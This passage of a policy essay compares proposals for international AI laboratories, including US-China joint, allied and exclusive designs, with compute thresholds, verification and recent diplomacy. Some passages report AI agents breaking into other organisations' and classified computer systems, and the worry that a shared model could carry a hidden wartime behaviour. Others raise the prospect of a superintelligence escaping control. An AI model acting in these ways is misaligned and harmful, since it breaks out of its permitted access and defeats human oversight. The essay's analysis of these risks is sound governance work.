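MacAskill worries that an international project would be slow enough to fall behind its competitors, or incompetent enough to lose control of its own AI. Hiring existing companies would reduce this risk, because the project would not have to assemble a new team. But Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 programme also relied on a private contractor and became notorious for delays and overspending.

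The safeguards would cause some of the delay. To protect the weights from foreign intelligence agencies, staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, submit to intrusive vetting and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Belfield expects this to drive some researchers away and slow the rest down. Dividing the compute between countries is also inefficient. In an experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when researchers spread the work across sites. The project could avoid this by keeping each training run in one place, but most of the runs might then end up in the United States.

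A successful project might become too powerful. Belfield estimates that it would reduce the number of frontier developers in the West from about four to perhaps one. Companies would have less freedom to experiment, and a mistake in the project's approach to training could affect everyone who used its models.

MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single country, because each member fears domination by the others and will insist on checks. He also argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so an extreme leader would find it harder to win over several governments than to misuse one. This argument works only if the allies can block decisions, so it supports MacAskill's full plan, which includes the founders' rule, more than it supports his draft treaty or Belfield's partnership. Belfield can reply that even consultation would make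 it harder for a president to hide a training run or a planned attack from partner governments.

Most of the world would still have little say in the laboratory. MacAskill calls the small founding group unrepresentative and unjust, and defends it only as perhaps the best arrangement the United States would accept.

Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He put the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding an adversarial race, second for security, and last for feasibility. Events since 2024 have given little reason to change the feasibility ranking.

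### Leaving China outside

Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because of the risk of espionage. He would continue to restrict China's supply of advanced chips but would share some information with it about planned training runs and safety tests, and perhaps allow inspections, to show that the partnership was not preparing a surprise attack. SCSP wants China in its forum, partly so that Beijing does not organise other countries around different rules. A forum can include China more easily than a laboratory can, because it has no model weights to steal.

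MacAskill's plan falls between these two. China could buy equity but could never block the founders when they all agreed, and it would have to stop unauthorised training above the threshold. If it refused, it would lose its AI-related trade with the members. A government that suspects the United States of seeking permanent dominance could see this as a demand to surrender.

Intelsat managed without the Soviet Union, which set up a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik stayed small because Soviet satellite technology lagged behind and most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic. China, by contrast, has companies that compete with the leading American developers, and it has strong reasons to keep building advanced AI. An American-led coalition might stay ahead of China, but it would not have the monopoly that is supposed to give its researchers time to be careful.

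## A joint laboratory of the United States and China

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the two countries should set up and run the best AI laboratory in the world together, so that neither could use AI to dominate the other. Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston. Their proposal gives China a larger role than MacAskill's plan, under which China could buy a minority stake in an American-led laboratory, or Belfield's, which would exclude China.

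### Why share instead of race?

Goldstein and Salib begin with the danger of war. If advanced AI gave one country overwhelming military power, being second could be fatal, so a government that saw itself falling behind would have a reason to attack before its rival finished building it. An attack is less likely if governments expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, because they would then see a year's lag as a commercial problem that isn't worth a war. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge a dispute over whether a trailing country could disable its rival's AI without starting a full-scale war.

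Goldstein and Salib call the obvious remedy, an AI disarmament treaty, a "nonstarter" because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines, inventions and wealth that the same models could produce. New START, in which the United States and Russia agreed to limit their nuclear weapons, did not have this drawback, since a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or health care.

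That is a good argument against renouncing advanced AI altogether, but a weaker one against narrower limits. The two governments could forbid certain military uses, or delay only the largest training runs, and keep most of the civilian benefits. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. One alternative they propose is an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications.

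Goldstein and Salib prefer sharing because a model, unlike a missile, costs almost nothing to copy. If the leading country handed over each new model, the other would catch up at once and neither would win the race. The idea seemed less far-fetched in early 2025 than a year earlier, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released r1. Goldstein and Salib (2025) noted in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that r1 matched recent American models such as OpenAI's o1.

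But neither government could trust a bare promise to share, because the other might hand over an inferior model and keep its best one secret. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory that stays ahead of everyone else. Each country would then know it had the best model available, because it would have helped build it.

### The design of OpenSeek

The laboratory would merge a leading American AI developer with a leading Chinese one. Goldstein and Salib's example is a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek into "OpenSeek". The laboratory would recruit the best researchers from both countries by offering the highest pay and the most computing power. Both governments would direct their AI investments to it until it had the most computing power in the world. Researchers would inevitably share ideas with colleagues from the other country, which Goldstein and Salib consider an advantage because the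 aim is for both countries to progress together.

The laboratory would train one base model and then fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further, into an American version and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. With less pressure to hurry, the staff could take more care to keep the system under control.

The two countries would also split roughly equally the inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models. Otherwise, sharing the model would mean little, because a country with 10,000 times less compute than its rival could run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival ran.

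This term is probably the hardest to carry out. To keep the balance that Goldstein and Salib want, the split would have to include chips in private data centres, not only those the laboratory owned. The United States would have to take capacity away from its own companies or help China acquire as much.

Each government would also worry that the other's engineers had trained the shared base model to behave differently in some rare situation, such as a war. Researchers have no reliable way to rule this out.

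Goldstein and Salib do not say where the laboratory would be or who would decide when its owners disagreed. CERN's members can settle disagreements by vote, but two partners with equal votes would deadlock. If all the computers were in one country, its government could seize them. MacAskill proposed dividing his project's compute between countries because of this danger.

### Could one side build a better model in secret?

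A joint laboratory reassures its members only if no secret project can overtake it. Suppose a secret project has one-tenth of the laboratory's compute and uses the same methods. Suppose those methods also become three times as efficient each year, so that training a model of a given ability takes a third as much compute as it did a year earlier. A model that takes all the laboratory's compute today would take one-tenth of it in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3), so the secret project would be about that far behind. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the lag would be only about 1.3 years (log 10 / log 6).

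| Hidden project's compute as a share of the laboratory's | Lag if efficiency improves threefold a year | Lag if efficiency improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One-half | 8 months | 5 months |
| One-tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| One-hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

A lag of one or two years might not reassure anyone. In September 2026, Trump said that the United States led China in AI by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". If he is right, a hidden project with one-tenth of the compute would be about as far behind the joint laboratory as China is behind the United States. The American government broadcaster VOA quoted Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, as saying that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up.

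The calculation also leaves out several things that would help a hidden project. Both sides would probably keep adding chips. If each doubled its compute every year while efficiency tripled, their effective compute would grow sixfold a year, and the lag would fall from 2.1 years to 1.3.

More seriously, the calculation assumes that the hidden team trains its model from scratch. Under Goldstein and Salib's design, each government would have the joint laboratory's model and could give its hidden team a copy. The team could spend all its compute improving that copy, perhaps in a single skill such as breaking into computer networks, and might soon overtake the laboratory in that skill. It could also learn the laboratory's methods from compatriots who worked there, and keep its own discoveries secret. A discovery that made training ten times more efficient would cancel out the laboratory's advantage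 in compute.

The team might not need to buy chips in secret, because chips that run models can often train them too. If a country's share of the inference compute were as large as the laboratory's training compute, its government could supply the hidden project in the table's middle row by diverting a tenth of that share.

Secrecy would also slow down a hidden project. The project could not recruit its country's most famous researchers, because the other side would notice if they left the joint laboratory. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

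The two governments would therefore still need verification. Inspectors would have to count advanced chips in both countries and check that chips assigned to running models were not training new ones. They could worry less about very small projects, so their task would be easier than enforcing a complete ban on AI development. But a small project would be more dangerous if it started with a copy of the laboratory's model, and inspectors could not easily detect that by counting chips.

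A joint laboratory would give each government less reason to cheat, because neither would fear being left behind. However, Goldstein and Salib argue for one because they believe a lead in AI could be decisive, and a government that shares this belief also has the most to gain from cheating.

Private companies could upset the arrangement openly. If the joint laboratory were formed by merging OpenAI and DeepSeek, it would still compete with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several Chinese developers. If one of these companies overtook it, that company's home country might gain the lead even though its government had kept its promises. To prevent this, the joint laboratory would have to outspend all these companies indefinitely, or the two governments would have to restrict the companies, making the joint laboratory an exclusive laboratory.

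### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are discussing the risks of AI, but not developing it jointly. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the delegations discussed how to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). After the visit, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising".

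In September the two governments held the first dialogue on AI within their regular trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, where he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

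OpenAI's agents had recently broken into other organisations' computers, and a similar accident between the United States and China could look like an attack. A paper on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that as AI systems become more autonomous, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from deliberate aggression. This confusion could make a crisis worse.

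The channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other and probably assign technical staff to the work. They might, for example, require notice when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

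On 10 November Bessent described his plans for the next meeting in a speech at a dinner in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. But he said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. At the same dinner, Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, urged both countries to make cooperation the main theme of the relationship and manage their differences properly, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

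Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported.

The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that none of the written statements from the meeting include this promise. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

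Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) says he gave no details of what they would be, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. The two governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN.

These agreements do little to meet the requirements of a joint laboratory. Each government decides what to report through the incident channel, so neither can use it to discover the other's hidden projects. Exchanging test methods could make both countries' models safer, but it would not give either country access to the other's models. The promise on military operations is a narrow form of arms control, and each government gives up little by making it because it does not restrict civilian uses of AI.

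### Who is willing to slow down?

The United States would have to give up its lead to join, and Trump has rejected the idea. After the September summit, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He accused the Chinese of wanting to stop American progress and said, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." Goldstein and Salib could reply that a lead of a year or two is not worth the risk of war, but a president who doubts that risk has little reason to give up the lead for a half share in a joint laboratory.

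Beijing has stated its position less bluntly. Chinese leaders talk about human control, but Chinese commentators expect their country's AI industry to keep advancing. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, state media and commentators said further American restrictions would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. They also thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. Each side attributes the other's interest in safety to weakness, so neither has much reason to see a proposal to slow down as sincere.

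Xi Jinping has proposed an international institution for AI, but not a laboratory with the United States. At the 2025 APEC summit, he promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai and that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. A body open to many countries would give China more influence over AI rules without requiring it to show its best models to the Americans.

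### Chips, copying and spies

American export controls would make an equal split of compute impossible. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy is the H200, a second-tier model, and they need a licence for it. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department also restricted their access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says the rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule would make it harder to put China's share of a joint laboratory's computers in a neutral country. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in response.

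The controls might become less of an obstacle as China makes better chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to develop their own chips, though Bessent thinks they are probably many years behind. If China caught up, the United States would give up less by agreeing to an equal split. But China would also depend less on the laboratory and could equip a hidden project without American chips.

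The United States now restricts access to models as well as chips. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes a de facto licensing system in which officials decide which models companies may release and to whom. One reason is the suspicion that Chinese groups could use American models to attack critical infrastructure. OpenSeek would conflict with these restrictions because it would give the Chinese government the best model in the world.

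American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their work through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with its models. Goldstein and Salib use these two companies as their example of a merger. Distillation would not matter inside a laboratory that shared everything, but OpenAI would first have to hand over its unpublished methods to a company it had accused of copying.

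Fear of espionage makes such a merger even harder to defend. An American president's opponents might attack a laboratory where researchers from both countries exchange secrets as part of their jobs. In June 2026, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of AI, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

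Good relations between the two presidents may not be enough to protect the laboratory, which would have to outlast both presidencies. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University says strategic competition will not easily change and warns against letting domestic politics hold the relationship back. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University adds that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents.

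### What the two countries could share

A grand bargain on AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", Chan says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But during the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that earlier contacts between the two countries helped make this possible, while a lack of such contacts impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. RAND concludes that US-China talks on AI now may be worthwhile even if they produce little at first. The talks could cover how each country governs its models without going deeply into the underlying technology.

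In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments would need reliable tests of whether developers had met such requirements, and a small joint team could help develop those tests. The team could practise on open-weight models, so neither government would have to reveal its newest systems or relax its chip controls.

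## One laboratory with the sole right to build the most advanced AI

A joint laboratory that competes with private companies has to keep outspending them. An exclusive laboratory would avoid this problem because its members would make competing work illegal. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an exclusive laboratory that would also be focused on safety, highly secure and collectively supported. Its member states would impose a moratorium on all other development of advanced AI.

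### What MAGIC would do

MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, instead of trying to build the most powerful models as soon as possible. They would look for designs that people can understand and that have predictable limits. Their first goal would be a provably safe model that matched existing systems. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

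Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for safer designs. Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network is safe, so if MAGIC applied its rule strictly, it might build nothing new for years. Success could also be dangerous, because if researchers found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, outsiders could use the method to make the largest existing models much more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

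The laboratory's first products would be narrow scientific tools similar to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Members could share the results equally because copying them would cost almost nothing. Hausenloy and colleagues hope this would attract states that would otherwise have no influence over AI.

Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws it would need. They describe only roughly how it could come about. The United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development would impose national moratoria, which would then become the basis for a treaty. They present MAGIC as one possible solution that could exist alongside other institutions. A later version of the plan, *Taking control* (2023), adds that development would proceed only once world leaders and AI experts had decided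 it was safe and beneficial.

### Enforcing the ban with a compute threshold

Hausenloy and colleagues define forbidden work by training compute, because large collections of chips are much easier to detect than new algorithms or data. Under their proposal, developers that reached a "Frontier Threshold" would face monitoring, reporting duties and audits in their own country, while training runs that reached a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. They suggest setting the Horizon Threshold at 10^24 FLOP, about one-twentieth of the compute that Belfield estimates was used to train GPT-4.

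Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a ban with the same limit but no joint laboratory. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also proposes requiring approval and monitoring for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

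The limit determines how many chips inspectors have to look for. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in a real training run, it performs about 10^21 operations in thirty days.

| Training compute | Proposed rule | H100 chips needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | 10 |
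| 10^24 FLOP | Ban (Hausenloy and colleagues; Scher and colleagues) | 1,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Permission from the joint project (Forethought) | 1,000,000 |

A million H100s would use more than a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, while a thousand would use about as much as a large office building. A low limit is therefore much harder to police, though it leaves a wider margin of safety.

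Better training methods would also weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek's r1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the 10^24 FLOP limit about fifteen months later.

Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time. But at the same rate of improvement, the limit would have to fall by a factor of 243 in five years, to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, to keep the same models out of reach. Four H100s could perform that much computation in a month, and inspectors could not realistically find every group of four chips. The moratorium would probably slow the improvement, because researchers discover better methods partly through large experiments, but it would still become harder to enforce each year.

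This is why Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. A research ban is more intrusive than a limit on chips. It is also harder to check, because a few people can develop a new training method without a large data centre.

### Sorting AI by risk

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes restricting AI systems according to their assessed risk. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) wrote it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. States would first sign a convention setting out shared aims, then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. An early protocol on public safety would sort AI systems into four tiers.

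| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No coordinated international restrictions |
| Two | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only a joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until it can be made safer |

Tier three exists because competing companies or countries might cut corners on safety. Systems in tier four would be off limits even to the joint laboratory.

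The protocol would also separate the laboratory from the bodies that oversee it. A council would make the main political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and another body would settle disputes. This is better than letting MAGIC's own researchers decide whether a model is safe, because their careers would depend on continuing to build models.

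However, the tiers depend on risk estimates that nobody can yet make with much confidence. Regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage in a nuclear plant to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the plant's design and the failure rates of its parts. AI developers have no comparable method, and the assessment would ideally come before training, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. The agency would probably still use compute as a first test.

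Tier three might also contain almost no frontier models for the joint laboratory to build, because it would cover only those that governments thought too dangerous for companies but safe enough for an international team. Scher and colleagues report that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction. A council that accepted that figure would presumably put superintelligence in tier four, where even the joint laboratory could not build it, while one that thought the risk was tiny might leave the same system to licensed companies.

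### Containing the models

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a later CIGI paper, discusses the laboratory's functions and governance and compares it with an "AGI Manhattan Project" run by one country. It also covers how to keep outsiders from obtaining the laboratory's confidential research parameters, and how the laboratory could detect and respond to global security threats from advanced AI.

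Biosafety Level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories are a proposed precedent for the AI laboratory's operating procedures and decision-making. Researchers there study the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola. They wear sealed suits with their own air supply, filters clean the air that leaves the building, and low air pressure inside means that a leak draws air inwards. An AI laboratory could use several independent barriers in the same way, so that one mistake does not cause a release. It could also require approval before each risky experiment.

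*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, applies a similar idea to AI research. It describes three safety tiers based on those for biological laboratories. Companies could continue low-risk work freely. Companies developing models slightly more powerful than GPT-4 would have to disclose their plans confidentially, submit to audits and keep the models' weights private. The riskiest tier would cover AI's equivalent of "gain of function" research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities.

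But many countries run their own BSL-4 laboratories, and no international body decides which pathogens each may study. Smallpox research is a closer precedent for a monopoly. After a laboratory infection killed a woman in Birmingham in 1978, other laboratories destroyed their stocks of the virus or gave them up. Only two sites, one in the United States and one in Russia, may now keep it, and the World Health Organization inspects both. Governments could accept this partly because the virus had no commercial value and they already had a vaccine.

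An AI laboratory would have to keep thieves from taking the model weights and keep the models from acting outside the laboratory. MAGIC would isolate its computers from the internet, divide researchers into separate groups and monitor their private lives. Staff could go to prison for revealing secrets, and non-compete clauses would stop them from joining similar projects later. Isolation from the internet would have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 to break into another company's systems.

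Hausenloy and colleagues think such secrecy is realistic because the Manhattan Project, America's wartime atomic bomb programme, stayed secret from 1942 to 1946 even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory, passed details of the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that protecting model weights from foreign adversaries would require a level of security "never seen before", even at Los Alamos.

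*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may need government help to keep model weights from states determined to steal them. An exclusive laboratory would have that help, and the Forethought plan lists easier protection of the weights as one benefit of a monopoly. But some of the intelligence agencies most capable of stealing the weights would belong to the laboratory's own members.

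AI is also making this defence harder. In June 2026, Miotti, by then head of the campaign group ControlAI, quoted General Joshua Rudd, who leads the US National Security Agency, in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. According to the article, Rudd confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest letting every state join the moratorium but only a few take part in the most sensitive research. This would reduce the number of possible spies, but the excluded members would have to trust a laboratory they could not enter. They also suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

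The laboratory would also be difficult to keep isolated once it had something useful to offer. It could share a new drug or protein design without revealing the model that produced it. But member states that wanted to use a general-purpose model throughout their economies would need either a copy of the weights or a connection to the laboratory's computers.

### From agreement to enforcement

The monopoly could last only if the United States and China both agreed to it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The national moratoria that Hausenloy and colleagues have in mind could therefore begin without China, but they would not hold for long unless China joined.

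CIGI's proposal would begin with a core group of states and eventually apply the rules to every state. Splitting the work between a convention and protocols lets governments agree on the easier questions first, but it can be slow. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and its first protocol in 1997, but the protocol didn't take effect until 2005.

Members would then have to check what happened in each data centre. Hausenloy and colleagues would require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to block forbidden training runs. They say these companies already track the size of their customers' runs, so no new domestic monitoring would be needed. This is less reassuring when a company like Google trains models in its own data centres, because it would be reporting on itself.

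Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China would each insist on verifying compliance independently. Each country's intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would trace chips from the factories, compare owners' reports with electricity use and demand inspections of suspicious sites. In monitored data centres, inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. This would expose some commercial and military secrets, a drawback that Scher and colleagues accept.

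In 2023, the compute researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. Inspectors could plausibly watch that many. The number will grow as chips become cheaper, so members would also have to control who can buy chips and chipmaking machines.

The laboratory would next need the companies' staff, unpublished methods and model weights. Hausenloy and colleagues expect researchers to come because only MAGIC would have the resources for frontier work. A moratorium would leave them few other places to do it. But a country that did not join could recruit the same people, perhaps with better pay and fewer restrictions on their lives.

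The companies' property is harder to obtain. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaign proposal, would give companies that contributed staff and intellectual property long-term contracts and a share of the laboratory's revenue. This compensation would be worth little if the laboratory spent its first years on safety research and gave the results away. Governments could instead compel companies to hand over their model weights, but the US Constitution requires compensation when the state takes private property for public use. Banning only future training would probably be cheaper, and the laboratory could then start from open-weight models.

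Finally, members would need a way to deal with states that refused to join. MAGIC's members would deny them advanced chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment. Scher and colleagues also propose economic sanctions and visa bans, and disrupting a dangerous project if these fail. They think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in or suppress every other developer. This is plausible for a small country that imports all its chips, but much less so if the United States or China is the holdout, because neither could easily stop the other without risking war.

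Even a weak state can resist sanctions. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The other nuclear powers could still deter it from using the bomb, but Scher and colleagues believe a single superintelligence anywhere could cause human extinction. In their view, one successful holdout would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

### Is a monopoly any safer?

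Miotti helped design MAGIC but now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), he argued that superintelligence would threaten every nation, whichever country developed it. He thinks slowing down would not reduce the danger, and he wants governments to ban superintelligence at home and seek bilateral agreements. In his June essay, he wrote that there was "no technical solution in sight" to keep humans in control of it.

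This objection also applies to MAGIC. Moving the work from a company to an international laboratory only removes the commercial pressure to hurry, and does not make a model easier to control. Removing that pressure could help a great deal if rushed testing is the main danger, but if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, even a laboratory that works slowly could build one that escapes.

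MAGIC's defenders can reply that it would not build a model until it had proved the model safe, and CIGI's fourth tier would forbid the most dangerous systems. Until the problem was solved, both rules would, if applied strictly, amount to the prohibition that Miotti wants. But a laboratory with the world's best researchers and computers might face pressure to relax the rules. After several expensive years without a product, members could decide that a weaker proof was good enough.

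Scher and colleagues avoid that temptation by leaving out the laboratory. They mention a joint global project as one way to avoid a race, but consider a halt the only acceptable solution. The halt would last until researchers had solved the critical problems, which could take decades. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement and could admit other powerful states. People could still use existing AI systems, and developers could train small models.

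| | MAGIC | CIGI's safety protocol | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build the most advanced AI? | The joint laboratory, if it proves each model safe | The joint laboratory, up to a risk limit | Nobody during the halt |
| How is dangerous work defined? | Training compute | Assessed risk | Training compute and type of research |
| Who must lead? | Initially the US and a few others | A core group of states | The US and China |

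Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would give up useful AI, end America's lead, hurt industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, argues that such proposals are unrealistic and ineffectual. It says that AI capable of designing a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, so hampering AI could block tools that would protect humanity. This objection is weaker against MAGIC than against a halt, because MAGIC would work on medicines from the beginning. Scher and colleagues would answer that no medical benefit justifies a 10% risk of extinction.

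Politicians have begun to consider banning superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain. The British bill, introduced by the MP Alex Sobel on 8 September 2026, would ban superintelligence at home and require the government to seek an international agreement. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

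In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their own legislation. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari also wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A ban thus has some support in both countries, but neither government has adopted one. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

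In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, argues that an arms race endangers the countries that lead it, because they could lose control of military systems that depend on AI. This is one reason a ban might emerge, since a government that accepted the argument would want one even if it expected to win the race.

### Who would control the laboratory?

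If MAGIC succeeded, whoever controlled it would have the most powerful technology in the world and no legal competitor. They could favour some members or use the models to keep themselves in power. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* warns that whoever develops AGI first could gain an insurmountable advantage, and that AI-run armies and bureaucracies could help an authoritarian government last unusually long.

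Hausenloy and colleagues rely on broad membership and a promise to share the benefits. But sharing revenue gives a country no control over a model, and their plan keeps most members out of the most sensitive research. CIGI's convention allows for a separate protocol to prevent concentrations of power over AI. If governments adopted the safety protocol first, they might create the monopoly before agreeing on how to restrain it.

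Defenders of a monopoly can point out that a race might also concentrate power, since a winning company or country may face fewer checks than an international laboratory would. MacAskill wants a project that has at least a short monopoly on AGI but leaves no single country in control of superintelligence. Weighted votes like Intelsat's and the divided encryption keys MacAskill proposes would make it harder to seize control of the project. Members could also limit the monopoly to a fixed period and require a new vote to extend it.

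*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that private companies, rather than a central laboratory, develop AGI under government rules, and that people around the world be able to buy shares in them. It argues that this would be more inclusive and practical than a project modelled on CERN, especially if AGI is close. Companies would not have to surrender their property, so governments could act sooner. But wide ownership spreads the profits more than the power. Small foreign shareholders could not stop an American president from taking over a company's data centre, and competing companies would still have a reason to rush.

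### Inspectors before a laboratory

The LessWrong post that calls a CERN for AI a distraction proposes that governments first sign a treaty that sets red lines (things no AI developer may do) and then create an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to member countries, but it does not build power stations or bombs.

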